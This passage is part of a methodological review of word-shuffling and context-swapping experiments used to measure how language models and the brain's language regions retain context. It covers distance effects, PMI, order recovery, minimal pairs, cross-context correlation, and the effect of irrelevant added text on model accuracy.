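Retraining is even less useful for studying single units. Chien and colleagues wanted to know what particular units of one LSTM retain, including the syntax unit, number 1150. An LSTM trained on shuffled contexts would develop different units, so its unit 1150 would have no special connection to the original, and it might not have a syntax unit at all.

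Training a classifier on the original model's hidden state avoids this problem, but it also measures only usable information, so the result depends on the classifier. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information in a form so non-linear that a given predictor can extract little of it. The hidden state may therefore still contain the information about who warned whom even if a simple classifier fails to recover it.

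### Comparing contexts that are equally strange

The original model can also be tested without retraining by comparing two equally unfamiliar contexts, such as the shuffled context and the shuffled version of the swapped passage. If "island" has a lower loss after the first, the difference is probably due to the words in the contexts, since unfamiliarity should raise the loss by about the same amount in both.

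This comparison isolates the effect of the words but not of their order. Isolating the effect of order would require two contexts that contain the same words and are both familiar to the model, such as the intact sentence about the queen and a coherent reordering of it. For longer texts, the easiest way to make such a pair is to reorder whole sentences, though this doesn't test word order within each sentence.

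Another option is to extend the padding trick, in which O'Connor and Andreas trained their ordinary model on some missing contexts so that missing contexts would be familiar to it. A researcher could similarly train one model on a mixture of intact and shuffled contexts, then compare its unit values after each. Both kinds of input would be familiar, and the comparison would use the same units, which isn't possible with separate models. But this would still be a new model, and training on shuffled text might change how it represents ordinary text.

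## What else changes when words are shuffled?

Shuffling a context moves words closer to or farther from the measured point, separates words that usually occur together, and puts full stops in odd places. Any of these changes can make a model seem to depend on grammar when it doesn't. Shuffling can also make word order look less important than it is, because the model may be able to work out the original order from the words alone, and because some shuffles leave traces of that order in the text. These problems remain even if the researcher has dealt with the unfamiliarity of shuffled text.

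### Distance from the measured point

In a random shuffle of n words, a word moves (n² − 1)/(3n) places on average, or about a third of the length of the context. The average is about three places for the nine-word context about the queen and about 171 for a context of 512 words. In a recurrent unit that keeps 0.9 of its value at each word, a word that moves from the start of a 50-word context to the end contributes about 175 times as much to the unit's final value.

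The last word of the context matters most, and a random shuffle of n words keeps it in place only one time in n. In the running example, the intact context ends in "storm" and the shuffled one in "the". *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* measured how much the latest tokens matter to GPT-2 Small, the smallest standard version of GPT-2, by averaging the model's predictions over every possible order of the last few tokens in a 50-token text. Perplexity was 30.1 with all the tokens in their true order and 49.4 when the predictions were averaged over both orders of the last two, one of which was the true order. Averaging over all orders of the last seven tokens raised perplexity to 177.1, and the model's top prediction was correct 14% of the time, down from 38% with the true order.

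The paper uses the Lord's Prayer to illustrate the problem. After "hallowed be thy", GPT-2 predicts "name". When the last four tokens are in random order, its most likely prediction is the second piece of "hallowed", because the first piece comes last in a quarter of the orders. The model gets worse at predicting "name" largely because of which token comes last.

The simplest remedy is to leave the final words alone, as Wald and Khandelwal and colleagues did. This keeps the words in the most influential positions in place, but words further back can still move a long way. Shuffling within small windows limits how far every word can move. In windows of three, no word moves more than two places, so its contribution to the unit above changes by less than a quarter. But much of the sentence survives, so if a window shuffle has little effect, it may have been too mild. One example in Mohammadi,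 Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, begins "we 'd need to it look again at", which is still easy to understand.

A researcher can also do the reverse, moving small groups of words while keeping the order within each group. This moves words about as far as a full shuffle does, but most neighbouring words stay together. In O'Connor and Andreas's experiment, moving groups of three words did about three quarters as much damage as a full shuffle in the nearer group of targets. The distance words moved can't explain all of that damage, because moving the groups also breaks the grammatical relations between them.

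### Words that belong together

Shuffling also separates associated words such as "old" and "fisherman". Researchers measure this kind of association with *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the two words, and P(a, b) is the probability of finding them together. Suppose "old" makes up one word in 1,000 and "fisherman" one in 100,000. If they were unrelated, they would occur together about once in 100 million places. If they occur together once in a million places, their PMI is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. A PMI near zero means that the words occur together about as often as they would by chance.

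Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, used PMI to test whether the brain's language regions need correct word order or only related words close together. In two experiments, 47 people read 12-word sentences in a scanner, one word at a time. The researchers scrambled some sentences by repeatedly swapping a random word with one of its neighbours. After seven swaps, "on their last day they were overwhelmed by farewell messages and gifts" became "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts".

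To measure local association, the researchers averaged the PMI of all pairs of words within a four-word window, which gives 30 pairs in a 12-word sentence. They counted negative values as zero. Even after seven swaps, the average was similar to that of intact sentences, because most words were still near the words they belonged with.

The brain responses hardly changed either when words were shuffled. In the first experiment, the language regions' response to intact sentences was a 1.06 per cent signal change. The response was 0.06 points higher after seven swaps, which is not a reliable difference, and 0.73 points lower for lists of unconnected words. Other volunteers, however, found the shuffled word order very odd. A single swap lowered their ratings by two points on a seven-point scale of naturalness.

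In the second experiment, the researchers added a condition that moved related content words as far apart as possible, producing strings such as "larger international tended biggest rises and the to firms companies offer pay". The response to these strings was 0.35 lower than to intact sentences, nearly as large a drop as for word lists (0.46). Mollica and colleagues conclude that the language regions mainly combine nearby words into larger meanings and can do so without correct word order.

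If that is right, a full shuffle can have a large effect because it separates associated words, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of grammar. But the low-association strings are also much harder to unscramble than the others. The researchers asked 180 people online to rebuild the original sentences. Accuracy fell at each level of scrambling, but in log-odds it fell more than four times as much from seven swaps to the low-association strings as from five swaps to seven.

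Mollica and colleagues reject unscrambling as an explanation because accuracy had already fallen between one swap and seven while the brain response stayed level, and because people in the scanner had only half a second per word, whereas those online had unlimited time. These are good arguments against the idea that people in the scanner rebuilt whole sentences, but weaker ones against the idea that they rebuilt some phrases and gave up when they couldn't. The researchers themselves suggest that giving up explains why some effort-related brain regions, which had responded more as scrambling increased, responded less to the low-association strings.

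### Predicting brain responses from scrambled sentences

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, applied the same scrambles to a language model. They used brain scans of 10 people who had read 627 ordinary sentences. The researchers ran each sentence through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and took its hidden state at the final full stop. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the response of each small brain region from this state, and tested it on sentences not used in the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

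For the main test, the regression was fitted on intact sentences, and GPT-2 XL was then given altered versions of the test sentences. The regression still predicted brain responses to the intact versions, so the score shows how much of the useful information in the model's state remains after the alteration.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Intact sentence | 0.35 |
| One swap of neighbouring words | 0.32 |
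| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Associated words moved far apart | 0.30 |
| The random order with the lowest PMI, out of ten | 0.28 |
| Content words only, in order | 0.28 |
| Nouns only, in order | 0.21 |
| Function words only, in order | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.01 |

Even the most damaging scramble kept about three quarters of the score for intact sentences, while swapping in an unrelated sentence removed nearly all of it. The match between the model's state and the brain responses depends mostly on which content words are in the sentence. The score for intact sentences is at the limit set by noise in the scans, which the researchers estimated at 0.32, so a better model could hardly have scored higher.

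Separating associated words made no visible difference here. The score was 0.30 when they were far apart and 0.29 after a few local swaps, which leave them close together. Reversing the sentence gave the lowest score of any scramble, although it keeps every word next to its original neighbours. Reversal also moves words further than a random shuffle (by half the length of the sentence on average instead of a third), so how far the words moved might have contributed to the low score. But the score for reversal did not differ reliably from the scores after three or more swaps.

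This doesn't contradict Mollica and colleagues, who measured how strongly the language regions responded when participants read the scrambled strings. In the later study, participants read normal sentences and only GPT-2 XL received scrambled ones. A score of 0.30 means that the model's state still carries much of the information needed to predict the brain's responses to the normal sentences, but it doesn't measure how a brain would respond to the scrambled ones.

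Kauf and colleagues also checked whether the regression did worse on scrambled sentences only because they had fitted it on intact ones. They refitted it on sentences with the same alteration as the test sentences. When GPT-2 XL processed each sentence alone, fitting on altered sentences gave almost the same pattern of scores across the alterations as fitting on intact ones (r = 0.96). The lower scores in the table are therefore unlikely to come from the mismatch between fitting and testing.

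The check worked less well when the model also received the earlier sentences of the passage, so the results without context are more reliable. With context, the regression fitted on altered text scored surprisingly well even for random words and unrelated sentences. The researchers suspect that the added context interacted with how they split the sentences between fitting and testing.

Refitting the regression takes much less compute than retraining a language model, and it lets researchers keep studying the original one. But it solves only part of the problem, because GPT-2 XL still receives unfamiliar text, which may make its hidden state unusual.

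In the last layer, the rank correlation between the hidden states for an intact sentence and for a list of random words of the same length was 0.39, even though the list contained none of the original words. A similarity of 0.6 for a shuffled context would therefore not mean that 60% of the information had survived. Studies that compare hidden states need a baseline of this kind.

### When the original order can be recovered

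Kauf and colleagues mention that scrambling might also have so little effect because GPT-2 XL may partly reconstruct the original sentence. Given "fisherman", "old", "the" and "warned", a model trained on English can infer that "old" probably describes the fisherman. A small effect of shuffling could then mean that the model uses word order but can recover it from the words.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* tested how often a model can recover the original order of shuffled text. In the experiment with 50 tokens of text, GPT-2 Small assigned a probability to each of the 5,040 possible orders of the last seven tokens. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time. When the researchers weighted the model's next-token predictions by the probability of each order, perplexity was 35.1, compared with 177.1 when they weighted every order equally. Recovering the order removed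 about nine tenths of the increase in loss caused by shuffling.

The researchers recovered the word order themselves by having GPT-2 score thousands of possible orders. If GPT-2 restored the order automatically when given scrambled text, its predictions after random orders would have been much better than they were. So the 83% shows that GPT-2 contains enough information to restore the order, but it is not evidence that the model does so while processing a shuffled context. The model may restore order less when predicting the next word than when representing a sentence as a whole, because scrambled text is weak evidence that a normal continuation will follow.

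The paper makes the same point with BERT, which the researchers fine-tuned on normal sentences for a set of language-understanding tasks called GLUE. On one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy was 83.7% with the original word order and 65.5% with a random one. The researchers then had GPT-2 Small search for the most likely order of the scrambled words, and BERT's accuracy with that order was 79.4%. Most of the information in the original order could therefore be recovered from the words, but BERT needed to receive them in a normal order to use it. Anyone who had seen only the first two results would probably have concluded that the original order contained essential information.

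How well a model can restore the original order depends on the amount of text. Mohammadi and colleagues trained models specifically to turn altered sentences back into the originals. They started from GPT-2 models that Kallini and colleagues had trained from scratch on altered English in 2024. They then trained each model further on 100,000 pairs of altered and original sentences, separately for conversational text, with about 12 words per sentence, and for books, with more than 40.

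| | Short sentences | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery after a full shuffle | 23% | 1% |
| Exact recovery after shuffling within windows of three | 17% | 25% |
| Grammatical relations after a full shuffle (F1) | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Grammatical relations after shuffling within windows of three (F1) | 0.53 | 0.77 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the grammatical relations in the model's output match those in the original sentence. On the short sentences, the fully shuffled input scores 0.18 because some relations survive the shuffle. The models restored far more structure than that in short sentences but very little in long ones. With the window shuffle, they did better on the longer sentences, perhaps because more of the surrounding text was roughly in place.

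GPT-2 Small's 83% came from a much easier task than the 23%, since the model had 43 tokens of normal text before the seven it had to order. Twelve different words can be arranged in 479 million ways. Exact recovery also counts valid alternatives, such as "About the storm the queen warned the old fisherman", as failures. The models in the later study were deliberately not trained on ordinary English before the restoration task, so an ordinary model might do better. The comparison between short and long sentences also has a weakness, because conversations and books differ in more than sentence length.

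Even so, a model's ability to recover the original word order is a plausible explanation for a small effect when words are shuffled within short sentences. It may partly explain why this kind of shuffle hurt the performance of O'Connor and Andreas's retrained models so little, since their training rewarded recovering the order. It is a poor explanation when the shuffle mixes hundreds of words, as in a full shuffle of 512 tokens.

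A researcher can test whether a model ignores word order or restores it by using sentences whose words allow two opposite meanings. For "The mouse chases the cat", *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* reports that the search returned "The cat chases the mouse". A model that restores the likely order would get this sentence wrong after a shuffle. If it also made the same predictions after both unshuffled sentences, it would probably be ignoring who chased whom. For natural text, the researcher could have a language model estimate how recoverable each context's original order is, then check whether shuffling harms predictions less when the order is more recoverable.

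### Order left behind in shuffled training text

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, by Sinha and colleagues, relied on the assumption that a model can't learn about word order from shuffled text. They trained several versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia. For some versions, they first put the words of every sentence in random order, or moved groups of two, three or four words. They then fine-tuned the models on normal sentences from GLUE. According to *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, the model trained on shuffled words scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the one trained on normal text.

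This result does not establish that RoBERTa learns little from word order, as it seemed to, because the models must have learned to use the position signal from something in the shuffled text. A version without any position signal scored 18.6 points lower. If shuffling had removed all information about order, the signal would have been useless during training, and leaving it out should have made little difference before fine-tuning began.

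*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* traces much of this to Sinha and colleagues shuffling whole words before splitting them into pieces. If the vocabulary divides "fisherman" into "fisher" and "man", then "man" still follows "fisher" after every shuffle. The model learns that the next position often contains something relevant, and what it learned remains useful when it later receives normal sentences.

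To test the explanation, the researchers trained much smaller models on 100,000 sentences and compared the vectors that represent each position. When they shuffled whole words, the vectors showed a clear pattern related to the distance between positions. The pattern was weaker when they shuffled word pieces, and it disappeared only when they drew the pieces at random from the whole collection, so that the words in a sentence were no longer related to its length.

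The last result means sentence length is also a clue. Short and long sentences tend to contain different words. For example, "thank" appears in the short sentence "thank you". A model can therefore learn a weak connection between certain words and positions, even if the order within each sentence is random.

Shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. In a random shuffle of n different words, each neighbouring pair has a 1/n chance of staying together in the same order. On average, a five-word sentence keeps a fifth of its pairs, while a 25-word sentence keeps 4%. The shuffled context about the queen, for example, still contains the original pair "about the".

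These clues help explain why the researchers' simple classifiers could recover word order from models trained on shuffled text. With 10,000 examples, a classifier correctly identified which of two words came first 72% of the time for one such model and 80% of the time for the model trained on normal text.

GLUE also seems to have been too easy a test. On harder tasks, the model trained on shuffled text scored 8.1 points lower on average than the normal one. Some of these tasks involve working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the topic equally well, so the answer depends on who did the explaining. Training on shuffled text therefore does harm a model's use of word order, but tasks that can be solved from a few key words don't show this harm.

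None of the obvious remedies is perfect. Shuffling word pieces instead of whole words removes more order but breaks up the words. A vocabulary of whole words avoids this conflict but can't handle rare words well. It is probably best to shuffle whole words and train two comparison models, one without a position signal and one on words drawn at random from the whole collection. Sinha and colleagues trained both, and the large gap between the model without a position signal and the others revealed the problem.

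Intact words are much less of a problem for a model trained on normal text and only tested on shuffled contexts. It has already learned that "man" follows "fisher", and the test measures how it uses the order of whole words. Leftover order matters most for the retraining method, because a retrained model can learn whatever traces of order the shuffle leaves.

### Punctuation and capital letters

A shuffle that treats punctuation marks as words moves them too. In the LSTM that Chien and colleagues studied, a full stop removes most of the preceding context, so its position could matter more than that of any word. Suppose a 300-word context contains 15 full stops, and the measured passage begins in the middle of a long sentence, so that none of the five tokens before it is a full stop. After a random shuffle, there is a 23% chance that at least one of those five is. The network might then lose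 nearly all the context before that full stop, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the loss to scrambled words.

The error can also go the other way. If the intact context ends just after a full stop, most shuffles move that full stop earlier, and the network may then retain more of the shuffled context than of the intact one.

The simplest remedy is to leave punctuation where it is and shuffle only the words around it. Kauf and colleagues instead removed the punctuation inside every sentence, including the intact ones, and always kept the full stop at the end. They measured the hidden state at that full stop, so the measured token was the same in every scramble. Removing punctuation makes the intact text slightly less natural, but it affects all conditions equally.

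Shuffling can also misplace capital letters. A capitalized "The" usually starts a sentence, so in the middle of a shuffled context it is an unusual token and a clue to the original order. Kauf and colleagues remove this clue by putting everything in lower case.

### One random order is one sample

A nine-word context can be shuffled in 362,880 ways, and some disrupt the text more than others. One order may keep "the old fisherman" together at the end, while another ends in "the the". A researcher who uses one order per text samples only one of these possibilities. Barenholtz's check with 20 orders showed that the choice of order can considerably affect results for individual text collections even when the overall average stays the same.

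For an average over many texts, it usually helps more to add texts than to add orders. If there are m texts with k random orders each, the variance of the average effect is

(T + S/k) / m

where T is the variance between texts and S is the variance between orders of the same text. Suppose both equal 1. With 77 texts and one order each, the standard error is 0.16. Ten orders per text reduce it to 0.12, but so does doubling the number of texts, with a fifth of the computing. Kauf and colleagues altered their sentences only once, and with 627 sentences this is probably enough for their averages.

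Claims about a particular sentence, or about a unit that reacts strongly to only a few sentences, require testing several orders of the same text. Mollica and colleagues partly did this in their second experiment. Half of the participants read the scrambled sentences from the first experiment and the other half read new scrambles of the same sentences, with almost identical results.

Random swaps can also cancel out, as when a second swap reverses the first. Mollica and colleagues compared each scrambled sentence with the original to make sure the intended number of swaps had taken effect. A full shuffle rarely restores a whole sentence, but it can leave a very short context close to its original order.

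### What a shuffling study should report

- What the researchers moved (pieces of words, words, groups or sentences), over how long a stretch, and whether they shuffled before or after splitting words into pieces.
- How far words moved on average, and whether the final words, punctuation and capital letters stayed the same.
- The average PMI between nearby words before and after the shuffle.
- How often a language model can recover the original order.
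- The result for random words, as a baseline.
- The number of random orders per text, and how much the results varied between them.

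## What else changes when one context is swapped for another?

Swapping a context changes its words, topic, style and grammar together. If the model's predictions change as a result, that is evidence that the model depends on the context, but it doesn't show which feature matters. The size of the change is also hard to interpret. It can understate the model's dependence if the new passage resembles the old one, or overstate it if the new passage misleads the model or doesn't fit the text that follows. Each problem has a remedy, but a passage that reduces one often makes another worse.

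### Many features change at once

Replacing "The queen warned the old fisherman about the storm" with "A young lawyer sold two paintings to the museum" changes every content word, the topic, the kind of event and the number of people involved. If a unit's value changes by 0.8, any of these differences could be the reason. Repeating the experiment with 30 other random passages does little to show which one, because most of them also differ from the original in nearly every way.

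A researcher can learn more from a swap that changes one feature and keeps the others:

| Feature changed | New context |
|---|---|
| Number of the subject | The queens warned the old fisherman about the storm |
| Who warned whom | The old fisherman warned the queen about the storm |
| Sentence structure | It was the queen who warned the old fisherman about the storm |
| Content words and topic | The nurse told the young painter about the letter |

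The shared segment has to suit all of these contexts. If "The queen" becomes "The queens", the "her" in ", and he thanked her" no longer has anyone to refer to, so changing the number also makes the segment fit its context less well. A neutral continuation such as ", and the whole village soon heard about it" avoids this.

Two sentences that differ in only one respect are called a *minimal pair*. With a single pair, the researcher can't tell whether a unit responds to the plural or to the word "queens", so they need many pairs with different nouns. If the unit changes in the same direction in nearly all of them, it probably responds to grammatical number.

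Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, used minimal pairs to test how language models handle connections between clauses and sentences. They argue that shuffling a text's sentences makes it incoherent but doesn't show which linguistic device is responsible. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. Both models are old, but the method works equally well on new ones.

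One test changed only a connective, such as "however" or "since", and measured the loss on the words after it. When "since" referred to time, replacing it with another connective made the continuation less probable for GPT-2 in 94–98% of cases, depending on the replacement. When "since" introduced a reason, the figure was 61–93%.

When the researchers replaced "as" with "since" in contexts where "as" introduced a reason, the continuation became less probable in only 28% of cases. "Since" can also introduce a reason, and does so less ambiguously than "as". The replacement therefore often suited the continuation better than the original, which a swap of the whole context could not have revealed.

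Another test kept all the words and changed only who said them. DialoGPT received "since the beginning of the year, i am a nurse" and then "i am a kindergarten teacher", with or without a marker between them for a new speaker. The second sentence contradicts the first only if the same person says both. DialoGPT gave the second sentence a lower probability without the marker in 59% of 4,041 pairs, where chance would give 50%.

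Even this small change may alter two things, because the marker also marks the start of a new turn, and some sentences are more likely there. Beyer and colleagues could have checked this by adding the marker between sentences that don't contradict each other. If the second sentence became more probable there too, the contradiction would not fully explain the increase.

Minimal pairs can only test features the researcher has thought of, so random swaps are still useful for finding units that depend on the context in some way. The researcher can then use minimal pairs to find out what those units respond to.

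### Passages that match by chance

Random passages also share features with the text they replace. Chien and colleagues drew their swapped contexts from the same novel as the intact ones, so characters' names, vocabulary and style often recur. Most of the novel is also past-tense narrative, so the swaps hardly ever changed the tense. A unit that tracked tense would have the same value after nearly all of the contexts and would wrongly seem insensitive to context.

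Features with only two values match especially often. Suppose a unit has the value 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. After the intact context about the queen its value is 1. The researcher then tries four swaps:

| Swapped context | Unit's value | Difference from the intact value |
|---|---|---|
| A young lawyer sold two paintings to the museum | 1 | 0 |
| The soldiers crossed the river before dawn | −1 | 2 |
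| Her brother lost the key to the cellar | 1 | 0 |
| The guests complained about the cold soup | −1 | 2 |

The average difference is 1, although the unit changes by 2 whenever the grammatical number changes. In general, if a share s of the swapped contexts have the same number as the intact one, the average is 2(1 − s). If 80% of the subjects in a novel were singular, the average after a singular intact context would be 0.4. The unit would then appear much less sensitive to context than one that responds to individual words, because individual words rarely match by chance.

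Halving every point on a curve doesn't change its half-life, so the timescale would still be right for this simple unit. But a real unit may also respond to other features of the context. Suppose the number part of the unit's value keeps 0.9 of its size at each word, while another part, which depends on the individual words, keeps only 0.5. Each swap changes this second part by 1, up in half of the swaps and down in the other half.

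In swaps that change the number, the second part raises the difference as often as it lowers it, so the average difference starts at 2 and halves in 6.6 words. In swaps that keep the number, only the short-lived difference of 1 remains. If half the swaps keep the number, the average over all swaps starts at 1.5 and halves in about 3.4 words. Swaps that happen to keep the number would cut the measured timescale almost in half. This may be part of the reason the number units in Chien and colleagues' LSTM had timescales of only about 3 words, along with the new subjects that often follow ", and".

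The simplest remedy is to label each swapped context by whether it matches the intact one on the relevant feature, and report the two groups separately. In the example with four swaps, the average difference is 0 for the matching contexts and 2 for the others, which shows what the unit tracks. Chien and colleagues used 30 swapped contexts for each sentence, so they could do this for grammatical number without running the model again. With several features, such as number, tense and shared names, they could use a regression to estimate the contribution of each.

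This doesn't work for a feature that all the passages share. To test for such a feature, the researcher needs passages from another source, such as a different book, which Sun and colleagues used. That reduces the overlap in names and topic but also changes the style, and the new passage will probably fit the shared segment even less well. O'Connor and Andreas deliberately kept the topic similar, so their swap is a weak test of how much a model depends on topic.

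### The break before the shared segment

After a swap, the shared segment usually no longer follows naturally from its context. In the example of the queen and the lawyer, the break becomes clear only at "her". A unit that reacts to unexpected words might have different values in the two runs at that word, even if it had itself retained nothing about the queen.

The break could also affect how quickly the network forgets. Chien and Honey suggested that some brain regions block old context when new input is surprising. If a network did the same, it might discard the swapped context at the break but keep the intact one. The activation difference would then mostly measure how fast the intact context fades. Their brain experiment has a similar imbalance, because only one of the two groups heard the shared segment after its original context.

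The remedy is to compare two unrelated contexts with each other, so that both runs contain a break. In *Multiscale temporal integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues (2022) did this with sounds to find out how much of the recent past affects the response of each part of the auditory cortex.

The preprint *Multiscale integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex* (2020) describes recordings from electrodes in the brains of 18 epilepsy patients. The researchers cut ten natural sounds into segments of equal length and played the segments in two random orders, so each segment occurred twice, with different neighbours each time. They repeated this with segment lengths from 31 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and cross-faded the segments to prevent clicks at the joins.

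For each electrode, let A(s, t) be the response at time t after segment s begins in one order, and B(s, t) the response at the same moment in the other order. The *cross-context correlation* is

r(t) = corr(A(·, t), B(·, t))

where the correlation is taken over all the segments at a fixed time t. When a segment has just begun, the response still depends on the previous sounds, which are unrelated in the two orders, so the correlation is near zero. It rises as the shared segment takes over. If the segment is longer than the stretch of sound that affects the response, there should be a moment when the neighbours no longer matter and the two responses are the same.

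Brain recordings are noisy, so the correlation doesn't reach 1 even then. Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore played each sequence more than once and correlated the responses to identical sounds in identical contexts. This gave a noise ceiling, the highest correlation they could expect. At one electrode in Heschl's gyrus, where the primary auditory cortex lies, the cross-context correlation reached the ceiling with segments of 125 milliseconds. At another in the superior temporal gyrus, which handles later stages of hearing, the correlation came close to the ceiling only with segments of about 500 milliseconds.

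The researchers then fitted a model to the correlations to estimate each electrode's *integration window*, the stretch of sound that substantially affects its response. They grouped 190 electrodes by distance from the primary auditory cortex. The median window was 84 milliseconds in the nearest group, 152 in the middle one and 281 in the farthest.

The researchers also tested whether the break mattered. They compared a segment in its natural surroundings with the same segment among random neighbours, which was possible because the short segments were pieces of the longer ones. The results were similar to those from two random contexts, so breaks probably had little influence on these windows. However, the windows are shorter than many single words, and a break in the meaning of a sentence could still matter for units that retain context over several words.

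The method also works on artificial networks. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021) applied it to DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition network with five LSTM layers. The study used 6,184 speech segments at each of 23 lengths and defined a unit's window as the shortest segment for which the correlation peaked at 0.75. The median window was 58 milliseconds in the network's first layer and 592 milliseconds in the last LSTM layer. With long enough segments, the correlation rose above 0.9 in 98.9% of units, so almost every unit became nearly independent of the surrounding speech.

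Keshishian and colleagues criticise Chien and Honey's method because it measures how long a response takes to become independent of the context, not how much input the response depends on. The two can differ in the brain, where responses lag behind the sound, and in DeepSpeech2, whose LSTM layers process speech in both directions, so that later sounds also affect the response. The objection is weaker for an LSTM that reads text from left to right, because its state at the fifth word of the shared segment depends only on the text up to that word, however long the segment is.

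Chien and colleagues could compare unrelated contexts with data they already have. Their 30 swapped contexts for each sentence form 435 pairs, or 33,495 across the 77 sentences. If these pairs gave about the same timescales as the comparisons with the intact context, the break probably would not matter. If a unit had a much shorter timescale with two unrelated contexts, the break might be clearing its memory in both runs. The shorter timescale would then be a misleading measure of how long the unit retains context in ordinary text, so the researchers would need to report both timescales.

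They would also have to choose between the correlation and the activation difference. If all of a unit's values were 0.3 higher after one set of contexts than after the other, the correlation would be 1 but the activation difference would be 0.3. The correlation is unaffected by a response to the break that is the same for every segment, which is useful here, but it also can't detect a real effect of context that shifts every value equally.

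Some randomly chosen contexts fit the text that follows them better than others. Beyer and colleagues shuffled the first four sentences of 1,871 five-sentence stories and measured GPT-2's loss on the last sentence. The loss was higher than with the original order in only 50% of the stories. In some of the examples they inspected, the last sentence followed quite naturally from the sentence that shuffling had placed before it. A researcher who swaps contexts can use the loss on the first few words of the shared segment as a rough measure of how poorly it fits the new context, then check whether the activation difference is larger when the fit is worse.

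### Misleading text and missing text

A swapped context removes the original information and adds new information, which may push the model's predictions in the wrong direction. After the sentence about the lawyer, a model may expect a gallery or a price, which leaves less probability for "island". To separate the two effects, a researcher also needs the loss without any context:

L_swapped − L_intact = (L_none − L_intact) + (L_swapped − L_none)

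The first bracket is the increase in loss from removing the original context, and the second is the further increase from adding the wrong one. Suppose the model gives "island" a probability of 8% after the intact context, 2% without a context and 0.5% after the swapped one. Each bracket is then log 4, or 1.39 nats, so only half of the total increase in loss comes from missing information.

The same distinction applies to units. Suppose the unit for grammatical number has the value 1 after a singular subject, −1 after a plural one and 0 without a subject. Swapping a singular subject for a plural one then changes the value by 2, while removing the context changes it by 1.

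In Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM, replacing nearby earlier occurrences of the target word raised the loss by up to about one and a half times as much as removing them did. This is some evidence that the replacement words themselves hurt prediction, but part of the difference could come from the different lengths of the two contexts.

Misleading text in the new context matters when the researcher wants to know how much the original context helped. The researcher can still conclude that the model is sensitive to its context, because a passage can't mislead a model that doesn't use it.

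No replacement for the context is completely neutral:

| Replacement | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Another coherent passage | Ordinary text of the right length | May mislead the model |
| Nothing (deletion) | Adds no content | Shorter text, which may begin in mid-sentence |
| Padding | Keeps the length and adds no content | Unfamiliar unless the model has trained with it |
| Random words | Keeps the length and has no overall topic | Unfamiliar, and single words may still affect predictions |

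Another option is to use many coherent passages and average the model's probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose four of five swapped contexts give "island" a probability of 0.5%, and the fifth, which describes a voyage, gives it 8%. The five losses average 4.74, but the average probability is 2%, which gives a loss of 3.91. The averaged prediction is roughly what a model would predict given only that some passage from the novel came before, so no single misleading passage dominates the result. A more exact version would give more weight to passages that fit the shared segment up to that point.

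### Irrelevant text before a question

*The Illusion of Robustness*, published in July 2026, put irrelevant text before questions that the models could answer without it, then compared their accuracy with and without the added text. Because the study removed nothing, any change in accuracy must come from the added text and not from missing information.

In the main experiment, the added text was 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters, such as "grfogdm". The researchers chose these because ordinary text might by chance contain something related to the question. They used ten such texts, and up to 500 questions from each of four collections. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of the ten texts.

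For each question, the change in accuracy is

Δᵢ = accuracy with added text − accuracy without it

The average of Δᵢ can be near zero even if the results for many questions change, so the study also reports the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of the change. Because some answers vary between runs anyway, the researchers estimated this variation from the runs without added text and subtracted it. The table shows some of the results for MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. All changes are in percentage points.

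| Model and questions | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Average change ignoring direction | Fall in the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Meaningless text can thus change a model's answers considerably, and sometimes improves them. In a swapping experiment, some of the effect might likewise come from the presence of other text, whatever its topic. The second bracket in the equation above therefore may not be due entirely to misleading content.

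The researchers then compared the invented words with random real tokens, random web pages and a conversation containing 20 unrelated questions with the model's answers. They tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. All four kinds of text changed individual answers. The unrelated questions had the largest average effect on both collections, probably because they look most like the task. A swapped passage from the same novel may be particularly distracting for the same reason, even though it also shares the most features with the original.

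None of the four kinds of text was consistently the safest choice. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, the invented words caused the largest fall on MMLU-Pro and the smallest on SimpleQA. The effects on individual questions were only moderately correlated between kinds of text, at 0.37 on average for MMLU-Pro and 0.24 for SimpleQA. Random variation in the answers lowers these figures. The researchers could avoid that variation in a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, by reading the probability of the right answer directly. The average correlation there was 0.70.

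The length of the added text mattered too. Even 10 tokens of invented words had a noticeable effect, but the questions affected by 10 tokens were mostly not the ones affected by 10,000. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two sets of changes was only 0.08. A replacement context should therefore be the same length as the original. A result that appears with only one kind of replacement may be caused by that replacement.

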